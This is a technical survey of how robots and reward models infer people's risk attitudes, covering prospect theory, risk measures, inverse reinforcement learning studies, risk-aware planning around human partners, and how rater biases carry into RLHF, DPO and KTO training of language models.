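Each pairing of a reward function with a planner, the process that turns rewards into choices, can be extended to match everything the person does in every situation, so watching them in more situations does not help the robot tell the pairings apart. Varying the conditions narrows down the reward only if the robot first assumes something about the planner. Without such an assumption, whatever the robot does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible robot could.

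Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. A program for the sensible explanation needs only a few extra lines to become one for the habit. Those lines run the planner on the reward and store the resulting behaviour as a fixed rule. The shortest program for the habit is therefore never much longer than the shortest one for the true explanation. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes only a few lines.

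They conjecture that the true explanation is much longer, because it has to include details such as why an irrelevant number has a larger effect on what people will pay for chocolate than for wine. If so, a robot that prefers short programs would favour one of the pointless explanations. The argument assumes the programming language is reasonable, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

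Choosing between these explanations requires an assumption that behaviour cannot show to be true, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. For example, assuming that nobody enjoys collisions rules out the second explanation, and assuming that rewards depend only on results, such as arrival times and collisions, rules out the fourth. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* tried to learn biases from data but relied on assumptions of this kind. One was that the planner is close to noisily rational, so the neural network started as a noisily rational planner and then adapted to the person's behaviour. The other was that the robot could learn the planner from examples in which it already knew the reward.

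### What one choice problem can reveal

A robot that models risk attitude makes a narrower assumption, that the person weights probabilities in some regular way and otherwise chooses noisily. In the collision example, let C be the collision penalty in seconds, w the weight the person gives to the chance of a collision, and D the extra time the safe route takes. The probability that they take the safe route is then

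P = 1 / [1 + exp(−θ·(w·C − D))]

Suppose the person repeatedly chooses between a route with a 1% risk and a safe route that takes 3 seconds longer, and takes the safe route 73% of the time. This gives the robot one equation, θ·(w·C − 3) = 1, with three unknowns, θ, w and C. Further repetitions of the same choice can only confirm that equation.

Varying the delay helps. If the share of safe choices falls to 27% when the delay rises to 5 seconds, then θ is 1 and w·C is 4. But the penalty could still be 100 seconds with a weight of 0.04, or 400 seconds with a weight of 0.01. To separate them, the robot has to see the same collision at another probability:

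w(1%) × C = 4

w(50%) × C = 45.4

Dividing the second equation by the first cancels C. The person gives the 50% risk about 11 times the weight of the 1% risk, while someone who used the true probabilities would give it 50 times the weight. The robot can infer that the person distorts probabilities, but it has two equations for three unknowns. If it assumes Tversky and Kahneman's weighting formula, δ must be about 0.69 to give a ratio of 11, which makes the penalty about 100 seconds.

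Asking the person about a collision that is sure to happen would make that formula unnecessary. Certainty has a weight of 1 in every version of the theory, so the longest delay the person would accept to avoid it is C. All of this assumes that each second of delay is as bad as the last. If it isn't, the robot also needs choices about losses of several sizes, as in the insurance study.

Some designers fit θ and leave the rest of the noisy-rational model unchanged. Fitting to choices about the 1% risk alone gives θ = 1 and C = 400, so the estimate of noise is exactly right but the penalty is four times too large. If the choices cover several levels of risk, no single penalty fits them all, and the best-fitting θ tends to fall, which makes the robot less confident in its wrong answer.

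This can still be worthwhile. In 2023 Gaurav Ghosal and colleagues reported that fitting θ to human data improved the inferred rewards, even when people had systematic biases, and that overestimating θ could do serious harm when the robot learned from a single type of feedback. They also found that when people act very poorly, a robot can learn more from their comparisons than from their demonstrations.

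### Coherent and distortion risk measures

CPT is one way to describe a risk attitude, but engineers often use a risk measure, which turns an uncertain cost into a single number. The simplest is the expected cost. Another is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. Someone who judges the quick route by its worst quarter of trips sees a collision in one of every 25 of those trips, because all the collisions fall in that quarter. With a penalty of 100 seconds per collision, they value the risk at 4 seconds, as the person in the collision example does.

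CVaR is a coherent risk measure, which means that it satisfies four conditions:

- a plan that never costs more than another cannot have a higher risk;
- adding a certain cost raises the risk by that amount;
- doubling every cost doubles the risk;
- the risk of two costs together is no higher than the sum of their separate risks.

Every coherent risk measure equals the highest expected cost over some set of probabilities, called the risk envelope. For the person who averages the worst quarter of trips, the envelope contains every collision probability from 0 to 4%. An envelope with only the true probabilities describes a risk-neutral person, and one with all possible probabilities describes someone who considers only the worst case. A wide envelope can also represent a person who does not know the odds.

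A distortion risk measure applies a curve h to the probability of an outcome at least as bad as a given one, much as CPT does, but it leaves the costs unchanged. It values the risk of collision at h(p) × C. CVaR is also a distortion risk measure. When CVaR is taken over the worst quarter of outcomes, h(p) is 4p, capped at 1. The table shows the longest delay worth accepting under each rule to avoid a 100-second collision.

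| Chance of collision | Expected cost | CVaR, worst quarter | CPT weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 second | 4 seconds | 4.0 seconds |
| 10% | 10 seconds | 40 seconds | 17.0 seconds |
| 50% | 50 seconds | 100 seconds | 45.4 seconds |
| 90% | 90 seconds | 100 seconds | 77.5 seconds |

CVaR matches the CPT weighting at 1% but greatly overstates the person's caution elsewhere. Other coherent distortion measures have a similar weakness. Their weighting curves can only flatten as the probability rises, so they always give a loss at least as much weight as its true probability and cannot explain why people gamble to escape a likely loss.

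### Ten drivers behind an erratic car

One of the few tests on people nevertheless used coherent risk measures. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) inferred both a driver's costs and risk envelope. They extended work from the same year by Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues, who used a simpler game and looked only one random event ahead.

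The basic algorithm handles single decisions with known costs. It starts with every possible set of probabilities for the random events. For each recorded action, it considers the sets under which that action would have been the best choice and finds the highest expected cost that any of them gives the action. The person's worst-case expected cost for the action cannot exceed this maximum, so the algorithm discards every set of probabilities that gives a higher cost. The remaining sets always include the whole of the true envelope. In a simulation with three possible events, the algorithm closely recovered the envelope after about 20 observations.

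If the costs are unknown too, the algorithm estimates the product of each event's probability and each cost's weight. The probabilities add up to 1, and so do the weights. Adding the products for one cost across all events therefore gives that cost's weight, and adding the products for one event across all costs gives that event's probability. In practice these estimates are only approximate, and they require each kind of cost to arise under several events. A penalty that applies only in a collision appears in a single product, again w·C, so its two factors can't be separated.

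A driver makes a sequence of decisions, and the robot sees the driver's response only to what the other car actually did. Singh and colleagues therefore used a different method for driving, in which they fixed the directions of the envelope's sides and adjusted the sides' positions, together with the cost weights, to maximize the probability of the driver's actions under a softmax rule.

Ten people used a steering wheel and pedals to follow a simulated car as closely as they could without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, that car kept its speed, accelerated or braked (30% probability each), or changed lane (10%). The drivers knew the possible manoeuvres but not their probabilities. For each driver, the researchers fitted the model to about a minute of driving and tested it on another.

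The new model predicted the distance between the cars more accurately than a noisy-rational model that used expected costs for all ten drivers. Its error was 2.6% to 22% lower, and about 11% lower on average. The largest gain was for a driver who stayed about six car lengths back. In this driver's envelope, the chance of braking ranged from roughly 50% to 85%, well above the true 30%. The two models had similar cost weights for this driver, so the gain came mainly from the envelope. The models did equally well for a driver who stayed about three lengths back and seemed risk-neutral.

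The predictions improved on driving the model had not seen, so the improvement cannot come from flexibility alone. The envelopes are harder to interpret. One driver often braked early, yet their envelope gave the leader's braking a very low probability and its acceleration a wide range of probabilities. The envelope may have been making up for a cost the model left out.

The leader's probabilities also stayed the same throughout, so the data cannot show how a driver would react to a leader who braked twice as often. Because the drivers had to learn these probabilities by watching, an envelope that exaggerates the probability of braking could reflect either caution or a wrong estimate.

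### Learning risk attitude when the rewards are known

The problem is easier if the robot already knows the rewards, for instance because they are fares and travel times. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, assume that a person estimates the value Q of each action and revises it after each result:

new Q = Q + step size × v(r + d·Q′ − Q)

Here r is the reward just received, Q′ is the value of the best action in the next state and d is the discount on later rewards. The expression in brackets measures how much better or worse things went than expected, and v is a value curve like the one in prospect theory. The person's expectation therefore serves as the reference point. Few participants followed that rule in the experiment by Baillon and colleagues. The model has no separate curve for weighting probabilities.

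The algorithm starts with initial values for the slopes and exponents of v, computes the action values they imply, and converts these into choice probabilities with softmax. It then adjusts the parameters to make the observed actions more probable, recomputes the probabilities, and repeats until the fit stops improving.

Ratliff and Mazumdar tested their algorithm only on simulated people. In a grid world, after 1,000 journeys, the predicted action probabilities differed from the true ones by 0.015 to 0.047 on average. The algorithm also did well with simulated passengers who could take a ride now or wait for a lower price, in a model built from Uber prices and travel times in Washington.

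In the most realistic test, the simulated person was cautious about gains and took risks over losses, but the algorithm fitted an exponential curve, which bends in only one direction and so cannot represent both attitudes. The average error was 0.054, compared with 0.015 for the right kind of curve, although the model still predicted the person's most likely path. For prospect-theory curves, these figures measure how well the fitted model reproduces behaviour. They do not show that the algorithm found the right parameters, because a change in one parameter can offset a change in another.

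### Two people who must predict each other

Some risk comes from not knowing what another person will do. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (Tian, Sun and Tomizuka, 2020) simulates two people leaving a room by different doors without bumping into each other. A level-1 person assumes the other will adapt to them, and a level-2 person assumes the other is at level 1. People at both levels use cumulative prospect theory (CPT) to value their moves.

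The algorithm infers each person's rewards, their level and the parameter γ that sets how strongly they distort probabilities. Using its current guess of the rewards and γ, it computes how a level-1 person would act and then how a level-2 person would respond. It updates the probability of each level after every move using Bayes' rule, and adjusts its guess of the rewards and γ to make the observed moves more probable. The other person's likely moves change from place to place, which provides the variation in probabilities that the algorithm needs.

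With 100 simulated demonstrations, the algorithm identified the reasoning level correctly in 86% of cases for one person and 92% for the other. The learned rewards had an average correlation of 0.88 with the true ones, compared with 0.54 for a standard method. That method ignored both risk attitude and reasoning level, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. The simulated people chose by the formula the algorithm was fitting, as in the crowd simulation by Tung and colleagues. All the rewards in the room were positive, so the experiment did not test loss aversion.

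### Questions chosen for the purpose

A robot can ask questions to learn a person's risk attitude instead of waiting for informative situations to arise. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that starts with a list of possible distortion curves, all treated as equally likely. It asks the person to choose between two options with known payoffs, uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each curve, and bases the next question on the answers so far. Because the update allows for mistakes, one careless answer does not rule out the right curve.

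The paper proves that two curves rank some pair of options in opposite orders if neither curve is a multiple of the other. It also proves that the method's remaining error shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of questions, provided the right curve is on the list.

One sample question offers two investment portfolios and lists their losses at every tenth percentile. If losses are spread evenly between the listed points, portfolio B loses less on average, 1.13 units against 1.33. It also loses less over the worst 10% of outcomes, 9.75 against 11. But over the worst 30%, portfolio A loses less, 8.33 against 9.17. The answer therefore helps distinguish an investor who judges by the worst 10% from one who judges by the worst 30%.

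In the collision example, a good question would be whether to take a 70-second detour to avoid a 50% risk. Someone who averages the worst quarter of trips values that risk at 100 seconds and would accept, while someone with the CPT weighting values it at about 45 seconds and would refuse. A question about the 1% risk could not distinguish these two people. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies the same principle to demonstrations, choosing situations likely to expose unknown parts of a person's risk envelope.

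These questions state the odds, but drivers learn them from experience, so a curve fitted to someone's answers may not describe how they drive.

### Other reasons for looking cautious

A person may avoid an option because its reward is low or because the reward is unreliable. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) presents an algorithm that infers a range of possible rewards for each action instead of a single number. In a small grid, a simulated animal could visit a goal with a reliable reward or one whose reward varied. It chose the reliable goal on nine journeys out of ten. From these journeys, the algorithm inferred that both goals were valuable and that the reward at one of them varied.

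It could do this only because it assumed that the animal disliked unreliable rewards. If the animal were risk-neutral, the same journeys would suggest that the second goal was worth less. The main experiments fixed the risk measure in advance as the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. Wu and colleagues found that the exact choice of measure mattered little as long as it was not too far from the demonstrator's own attitude. They leave learning the risk measure to later work.

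Recordings of mice exploring an arena also provided a partial check on the inferred rewards, which is rare. The average inferred reward had a correlation of about 0.3 with measured dopamine, a chemical signal in the brain that earlier work had linked to reward. This is some evidence that the method found something real, but the correlation is weak.

How far ahead people look can also affect how cautious they seem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) infers a person's reward together with their planning depth. The algorithm learns one reward function and a separate policy for each of several depths, from 2 to 10 steps in a street-crossing game. Another network then estimates how much weight to give each depth in the current situation. The paper cites Armstrong and Mindermann's result as a reason why it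 needs to assume something about how people plan, and it assumes that the reward is the same at every depth.

The researchers tested the model on real players against a standard method that assumes people plan without a limit on depth. In episodes it had not seen, the model correctly predicted 64.7% of actions for 52 people playing the street-crossing game, compared with 54.9% for the standard method, and 71.8% for 47 people playing a highway game, compared with 62.9%. Measures based on the inferred depth also correlated with players' own reports of anxiety and impulsiveness.

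The model does not include risk attitude. If a player waits at the kerb because they overweight a small chance of being hit, the algorithm can attribute the wait only to the reward or the planning depth. Showing players the same crossing with several different chances of a collision could help separate these explanations.

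## Planning around a partner who distorts risk

A robot can use even a rough estimate of someone's risk attitude to choose its own actions. In the collision example, the person's caution could come from a strong dislike of collisions or from overweighting the 1% risk. The robot has to separate these explanations if it is learning the person's rewards, but not if it only has to stay out of their way at that level of risk, since both lead to the same prediction.

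### One planning cycle

Suppose a delivery robot and a person make the same trip every day. The person can walk through a crowded hall, with a 1% chance of a collision, or take a narrow corridor that is safe but 3 seconds slower. If both use the corridor, the robot loses 10 seconds waiting behind the person. If the robot uses the hall, it always loses 4 seconds. The robot should therefore use the corridor only if the chance of meeting the person there is below 40%.

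The robot lists the person's options and their odds, and predicts a choice under each risk attitude it considers possible. Suppose it considers two, and in both cases θ = 1 and a collision is as bad as 100 seconds of delay. A risk-neutral person takes the corridor 12% of the time. A person who gives the 1% risk a decision weight of 0.040 takes it 72% of the time. If the robot considers the two equally likely, it predicts the corridor with a probability of 42%. Its expected wait in the corridor is 4.2 seconds, so it uses the hall.

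The robot then observes which route the person takes. If they take the corridor, Bayes' rule raises the probability that they overweight the risk from 50% to 86%, and the predicted chance that they take the corridor next time rises to 64%. If they take the hall, these probabilities fall to 24% and 26%. In that case, the robot's expected wait in the corridor is 2.6 seconds, short enough that it uses the corridor on the next trip.

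The distorted weight enters only the prediction of the person's choice. When the robot compares its own routes, it uses undistorted averages.

This example leaves out the person's predictions about the robot. Someone who expects the robot to block the corridor may avoid the corridor, so the robot has to account for what the person expects it to do.

### Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind

*Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind* (Smith and Zhang, 2025) addresses this problem when the robot does not know its partner's risk attitude in advance. Psychologists use "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. In simulations, Smith and Zhang compared an agent that reasons about its partner's risk attitude and adapts to it with one that assumes a rational partner. The adaptive agent did significantly better on team performance, smoothness of coordination, predictability and compliance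 with the partner's risk preferences.

They explain how to train the simulated partners in a short companion paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). Like the learners in Ratliff and Mazumdar's model, these partners revise the value Q of an action after each step. However, they move it towards the CPT value of everything that could have happened, instead of the single result that did:

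new Q = Q + step size × [CPT(r + d·V′) − Q]

Here r is the reward, d is the discount on later rewards, and V′ is the value of the next state. Each state the action could lead to has a known probability, so CPT can distort those probabilities, which a value curve alone cannot do.

The training covers a range of CPT parameters and needs no human data. Because the two players predict each other, the training uses levels of reasoning like those in the room-exit model of Tian and colleagues, with noisy choices at each level.

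The companion paper also reports an experiment on what happens when the robot has the wrong model. Smith and Zhang trained one robot to work with many kinds of risk-averse partners and another with many kinds of risk-seeking ones. They analyzed games played by 38 people, who each played seven, pursuing a target together with a robot. The researchers told some people that there was a high chance of a large penalty, to make them cautious, and told others that there was a low chance of a small one, to make them bold. They excluded eight people who did not respond as intended.

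Teams with a mismatched robot earned less reward, completed fewer tasks and took longer to finish their games. People also rated the mismatched robot as less trustworthy, and their trust in it fell over time. It pushed teams against the person's preferences, so cautious people ended up in teams that took more risks and bold people in teams that took fewer.

The experiment shows that expecting the wrong risk attitude does harm, but it is weak evidence for CPT. Someone who hears that a large penalty is likely will avoid it even if they maximise expected reward, so the instructions could have changed people's behaviour without any distortion of probabilities. Both robots also assumed a particular attitude, so the experiment did not compare CPT with the noisy-rational model.

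The adaptive agent's advantage over the rational-partner baseline has been shown only in simulations. Real people may follow a rule of thumb that no set of CPT parameters reproduces, in which case the robot would settle on the closest set.

### Why a plan can fall apart halfway

CPT scores one gamble at a time, but most tasks involve several decisions in a row. A designer can apply it to the total result of the sequence or apply it at every step, and the two methods can give different answers.

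Suppose a game ends immediately with no prize 75% of the time. Otherwise, the player chooses between a guaranteed $100 and an 80% chance of $130. At the start of the game, a plan to take the $100 has a 25% chance of paying $100, while a plan to gamble has a 20% chance of paying $130. The table shows the scores for both plans, calculated with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters.

| Plan for the second stage | Whole game, scored at the start | Step by step, scored at the start | Scored on reaching the second stage |
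|---|---|---|---|
| take the $100 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 57.5 |
| gamble on the $130 | 18.9 | 12.8 | 44.0 |

A player who evaluates the whole game in advance plans to gamble. If they reach the second stage, the $100 becomes certain and they value it more than the gamble, so they abandon the plan. Economists call this time inconsistency. It cannot happen to a player who maximizes expected utility, because the 25% chance of reaching the second stage multiplies the expected utility of both plans equally.

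The step-by-step method starts at the end, replacing the gamble with the certain sum the player values equally, about $74. It then scores a 25% chance of that sum. The player prefers the $100 at both points, so they never change their mind.

Kahneman and Tversky's two-stage game had the same structure, and 78% of people, choosing before the game began, took the certain prize. The step-by-step method fits this result better, since scoring the whole game predicts the same choice as in the one-stage version, where most people gambled. But this was only one experiment, and the money was imaginary. The same question arises for other ways of measuring risk. In the balloon task, each pump of a virtual balloon earns more but may burst it. *Optimal Risk-Sensitive Behavior in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART)* distinguishes people who commit to a level of caution at the first pump from people who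 reapply it at every pump.

A robot that predicts a partner's whole route from their initial preferences could therefore prepare for a gamble the partner never takes. It can reduce this error by recalculating the partner's CPT values from their current position whenever it replans.

Step-by-step scoring applies the value curve again at every step unless the algorithm converts each CPT value back into an equivalent sum. The update rule in Smith and Zhang's companion paper skips this conversion and uses each value directly in the next calculation. With the median parameters, a reference point of zero and no discount, a certain $100 scores 57.5 if the next action earns it but only 35.4 if the action after that does. A certain loss of $1 scores −2.25 in the first case and −4.6 in the second. Dividing the same task into more steps can therefore change the predicted choice, although the risks are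 the same.

### What it costs to compute a CPT plan

Planning for expected reward is efficient because the planner can use the Bellman equation to find the best action in each state from the values of the states that can follow. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (Lepel and Barakat, 2024) explains that no such equation holds when CPT applies to the total reward. The weight of a result depends on its rank among all the possible totals, so the planner cannot score one part of the task without the rest.

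The best plan may also depend on the total reward so far. Someone who is $30 down may take a risk to get back to zero that they would refuse if they were $30 up. Lepel and Barakat proved that, when rewards follow directly from states and actions, the planner needs to know only the current state, the time and the total reward so far.

It may even have to choose between options by tossing a coin. With the median parameters, a 50% chance of $100 scores 24.2 and a 10% chance of $250 scores 24.0. A coin toss between them gives a 5% chance of $250 and a 25% chance of $100, which scores 27.7, more than either option alone. Under expected utility, the coin toss could never score higher than the better option. It does under CPT because it cuts the chance of the largest prize from 10% to 5%, and CPT gives the smaller chance proportionally more weight.

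Brihaye and colleagues give a method for tasks that give a reward only at the end. In their example, someone has two coupons, each good for one bet. A safe bet has a 95% chance of winning €20, while a risky one costs €5 and has an average net gain of €23.30. Taking the risky bet twice gives the highest average gain. With only one coupon, a person who follows CPT would take the safe bet, but with two, the best CPT plan is one bet of each kind.

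Brihaye and colleagues' algorithm finds every combination of outcome probabilities that a plan could produce, then searches them for the highest CPT value, to within a chosen margin of error. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the task but exponentially with the number of outcomes. If the search divides each probability into 100 intervals, four outcomes give 100 million cells to check and ten give 10²⁰. The algorithm may therefore be practical for a task in a large building if there are only four possible outcomes, but it may be impractical for a short walk scored by its exact duration, because the duration could take many values. Calculating the CPT value of one fixed plan takes only polynomial time, so a robot could still compare a short list of plans that a person might be following.

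Lepel and Barakat avoid the full search with a policy-gradient method, which improves a plan through small adjustments. The method simulates many attempts at the task, sorts their total rewards and estimates how much each total adds to the CPT value. It then makes the actions that led to valuable totals more likely. In tests on grids up to 9 by 9, it scaled better to larger grids than an older method that estimated the effect of adjustments only by trying them and comparing CPT values.

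The method is only guaranteed to find a plan that small adjustments cannot noticeably improve, and a very different plan might be better. The number of simulated attempts needed grows with roughly the fourth power of the precision, so halving the permitted error takes about 16 times as many. The guarantee also requires a weighting curve whose ends are not infinitely steep. The usual curves don't meet this requirement, so Lepel and Barakat flatten their ends slightly, which changes the weights of the very rare events that matter most in a collision.

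In *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (2021), Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues instead add up CPT values step by step, which restores a form of the Bellman equation. They prove that repeated updates converge under certain conditions on the value and weighting curves. But their equation distorts only the immediate cost and averages over the next states with the true probabilities. The modeled person therefore overweights a small chance of collision if it is represented as a random immediate cost, but not if it is represented as a chance of moving to a bad state.

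All three methods assume the designer already knows the CPT parameters. A robot that considers ten risk attitudes needs ten sets of predictions, which is a good reason to do the training in advance, as Smith and Zhang did.

### Planning without a model of risk attitude

A robot can also protect itself from bad predictions without finding out why they fail. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) keeps the noisy-rational model but has the robot estimate θ as it watches the person move. When the person does something unlikely under the model, the estimate of θ falls and the predictions spread over more of the places the person might go. The robot then plans a path that keeps the predicted chance of a collision below a limit. In 2019 Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues extended the approach to several robots and people, and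 *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) speeds it up with specialised computation.

In the corridor example, suppose the robot assumes the person is risk-neutral and treats θ values of 1 and 0.1 as equally likely. It predicts a 28% chance that the person will take the corridor, and takes the corridor itself. After seeing the person there twice, the robot assigns a probability of 93% to θ being 0.1, and the predicted chance that the person will take the corridor rises to 43%. The robot switches to the hall, although it has learned nothing about the person's attitude to risk.

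However, lowering θ can never raise the prediction above 50%, and the person takes the corridor 72% of the time. If the hall delays the robot by 6 seconds instead of 4, the robot should avoid the corridor only when the chance of meeting the person is above 60%. The confidence-based robot would therefore keep using the corridor and waiting.

Worst-case planning assumes the person may do anything physically possible. The table shows the robot's average delay per trip under each approach, after it has seen enough choices for its estimates to stabilize.

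| How the robot plans | Risk-neutral person | Person who overweights the risk, hall costs 4 seconds | Person who overweights the risk, hall costs 6 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| assumes risk neutrality | 1.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| lowers its confidence | 1.2 | 4.0 | 7.2 |
| tracks risk attitude | 1.2 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| assumes the worst | 4.0 or 6.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

The robot that tracks risk attitude does best here because the person's attitude exactly matches one of the two it considers. The robot that plans for the worst case wastes time guarding against the risk-neutral person, who is rarely in the corridor, and in a dense crowd it might find no path guaranteed to be clear.

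The ranking can change when a wrong prediction causes a collision instead of a delay. If a car's model has high confidence that an oncoming driver overweights small risks, the car will predict that the driver will brake, and may pull out in front of one who doesn't. Worst-case planning prevents this as long as its assumptions about speed and braking are correct. Lowering confidence in the model helps only after the driver has done something unexpected, which may be too late. The collision limit is only as reliable as the predicted probabilities.

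A robot could combine these approaches by tracking several risk attitudes and a θ for how well any of them fits. If every candidate predicted badly, θ would fall and the robot would leave more room. Smith and Zhang's experiment with mismatched robots supports a safeguard like this, and they leave planning for errors in the model of the person to future work.

### Predicting a distortion or adopting it

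A robot can predict distorted choices and still pursue undistorted goals, as the delivery robot does, but some researchers give the robot itself a CPT objective. Ramasubramanian and colleagues do this to make the robot behave like a human user. *Deep CPT-RL* takes navigation robots trained with ordinary deep reinforcement learning and modifies them to maximise CPT value. In a simulated crowd, the modified robots had fewer bad outcomes and were only slightly slower.

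That does not show that a robot should distort probabilities. Giving a 1% risk a weight of 4% has the same effect as making the collision penalty four times as large, so a designer could get similar caution by raising the penalty. CPT also produces behaviour that few designers would want. With the median parameters, a robot facing a certain delay of 90 seconds would prefer a 95% chance of a 100-second delay, which is 5 seconds worse on average. Lepel and Barakat trained an agent that showed this pattern. It preferred a certain 2 points to an even chance of 5 or nothing, but took the gamble when the same amounts were losses.

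Predicting a person's view of risk is harder to separate from adopting it when the person and the robot share the result. Smith and Zhang count compliance with the partner's risk preferences as an improvement, so a robot scores better when the team takes the risks its partner would choose. That measure is right if the person's caution is a preference, but if the caution comes from misjudging a 1% risk, the robot scores well for repeating the mistake.

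## Human comparisons used to train language models

A language model trained on people's judgements can also repeat their mistakes about risk. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, that scores answers. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

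Developers fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, with θ fixed at 1. If 73% of raters prefer one answer, its best-fitting score is about 1 point higher than the other's, and if 95% prefer it, the gap is about 2.9 points. The gap therefore measures how consistently raters choose one answer over the other, which isn't the same as how much better it is.

A popular alternative, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), skips the reward model but keeps the formula. It scores an answer by how much training has raised that answer's probability. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists two ways, both unrelated to risk, that real comparisons violate the formula's assumptions. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and different raters want different things.

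### When a rater has to weigh risks

Someone choosing between two finished poems can read both, so the choice involves no gamble, but the value of medical advice depends on what happens to the patient. Suppose one answer tells a person with a headache to rest at home, with a 1% chance of missing an illness as bad as losing 100 hours. The other sends them to a clinic, which takes 3 hours. These numbers match the collision example, so with θ = 1, a rater who uses the true probability prefers the clinic answer 12% of the time, while one who gives the 1% risk a weight of 0.040 prefers it about 72% of the time.

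A reward model trained on the second rater's comparisons would score the clinic answer 1 point higher, when by average cost it should be 2 points lower. Because the reward model scores each answer as a whole, it can copy the rater's ranking without inferring an exaggerated penalty for illness like the one the robot inferred for collisions. The language model then learns to tell people with headaches to go to the clinic.

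Nobody tells the rater that the risk is 1%, either. A doctor who has seen hundreds of harmless headaches could give it too little weight, and a lay rater who has read about brain tumours could give it too much. None of the experiments described below tested whether people rating text give small chances too much weight. Only one had people judge risky behaviour, but it used videos of driving and changed what people believed about the driver.

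### What raters believe about the agent

A comparison of two recordings can also involve risk when nothing goes wrong in either one. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that reaches its destination quickly along the edge of a cliff, or slowly by a road far from it. If the rater prefers the cliff road, a car trained on that preference may try to copy the route, steer less accurately than the car in the recording, and fall.

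The usual model of preferences adds up the rewards for what happened in each recording, so it leaves out this danger. Another model scores each action by how well things would turn out if the agent acted perfectly afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues replace perfect behaviour with the behaviour the rater expects from the agent. The resulting values go into the same softmax formula.

In a simplified setting without noise, if a rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained agent provably loses at most δ/(1 − d) in expected reward, where d is the discount factor for later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, this limit is 100 times the rater's error.

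They then simulated raters training an agent in a small grid with a goal and two cliffs. The agent made random moves at a fixed rate, and the raters' assumption about that rate could be wrong. When the agent made no random moves, its average return was 7.92 with raters who knew this and 3.47 with raters who expected random moves half the time. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four rates tested. The exception was an agent that moved at random 10% of the time, which averaged 3.11 with raters who thought it made no random moves and 1.47 with raters who knew the true rate.

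In the human study, the researchers split 259 people into three groups. One group first watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving on the same route, but one car was faster and the other more cautious, for example staying behind a slow vehicle instead of overtaking it.

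People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crash would be the more cautious one about 31 percentage points more often than the other person would. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. Attention checks removed 113 people and random balancing removed 8 more, leaving 138. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence.

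This is evidence that raters consider what an agent might do wrong. It is not evidence that they distort probabilities, and neither are Smith and Zhang's instructions about penalties. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters representative recordings of the agent's current behaviour. This could correct a wrong belief about the odds, but it might not help a rater who knows that a risk is 1% and still weights it as if it were 4%.

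### Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation

The best-known attempt to bring prospect theory into language-model training is Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO). Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced it in *KTO* (2024) to train models on single answers marked good or bad, because such labels are cheaper to collect than comparisons.

For each answer, let r be the logarithm of its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the original model. The reference point z is the average of r over the answers the model in training would give. KTO then calculates

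value of a good answer = λ₁ / [1 + exp(−k·(r − z))]

value of a bad answer = λ₂ / [1 + exp(−k·(z − r))]

and training minimises the average of λ₁ minus the value for good answers and λ₂ minus the value for bad ones. This makes good answers more probable and bad ones less so.

KTO uses prospect theory's idea of a reference point and of a value curve that flattens on both sides of it. At k = 0.1 and λ₁ = 1, raising r from z to z + 10 adds 0.23 to the value of a good answer, the next 10 add 0.15, and the 10 after that add 0.07. Ethayarajh and colleagues used this S-shaped curve because the 1992 power function made training numerically unstable.

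In KTO, the weights λ₁ and λ₂ take the place of loss aversion. Both are 1 by default, so standard KTO has no loss aversion. When the numbers of good and bad examples differ, the recommended settings give the good examples 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. Tversky and Kahneman's median participant weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains.

KTO leaves out probability weighting because Ethayarajh and colleagues reasoned that people never see the full distribution of answers a language model could give. But a rater can still distort the chance that following an answer will lead to harm. KTO's gains and losses are changes in the log-probability of a text, and nobody chooses between gambles. If the cautious rater marked the clinic answer good and the other bad, KTO would train the model toward the same excessive caution as RLHF.

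In early experiments with GPT-4 as the judge, KTO did as well as or better than DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. In one test, replacing DPO with KTO raised a model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 40.0% to 53.5%. KTO also outperformed DPO on one model even after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples.

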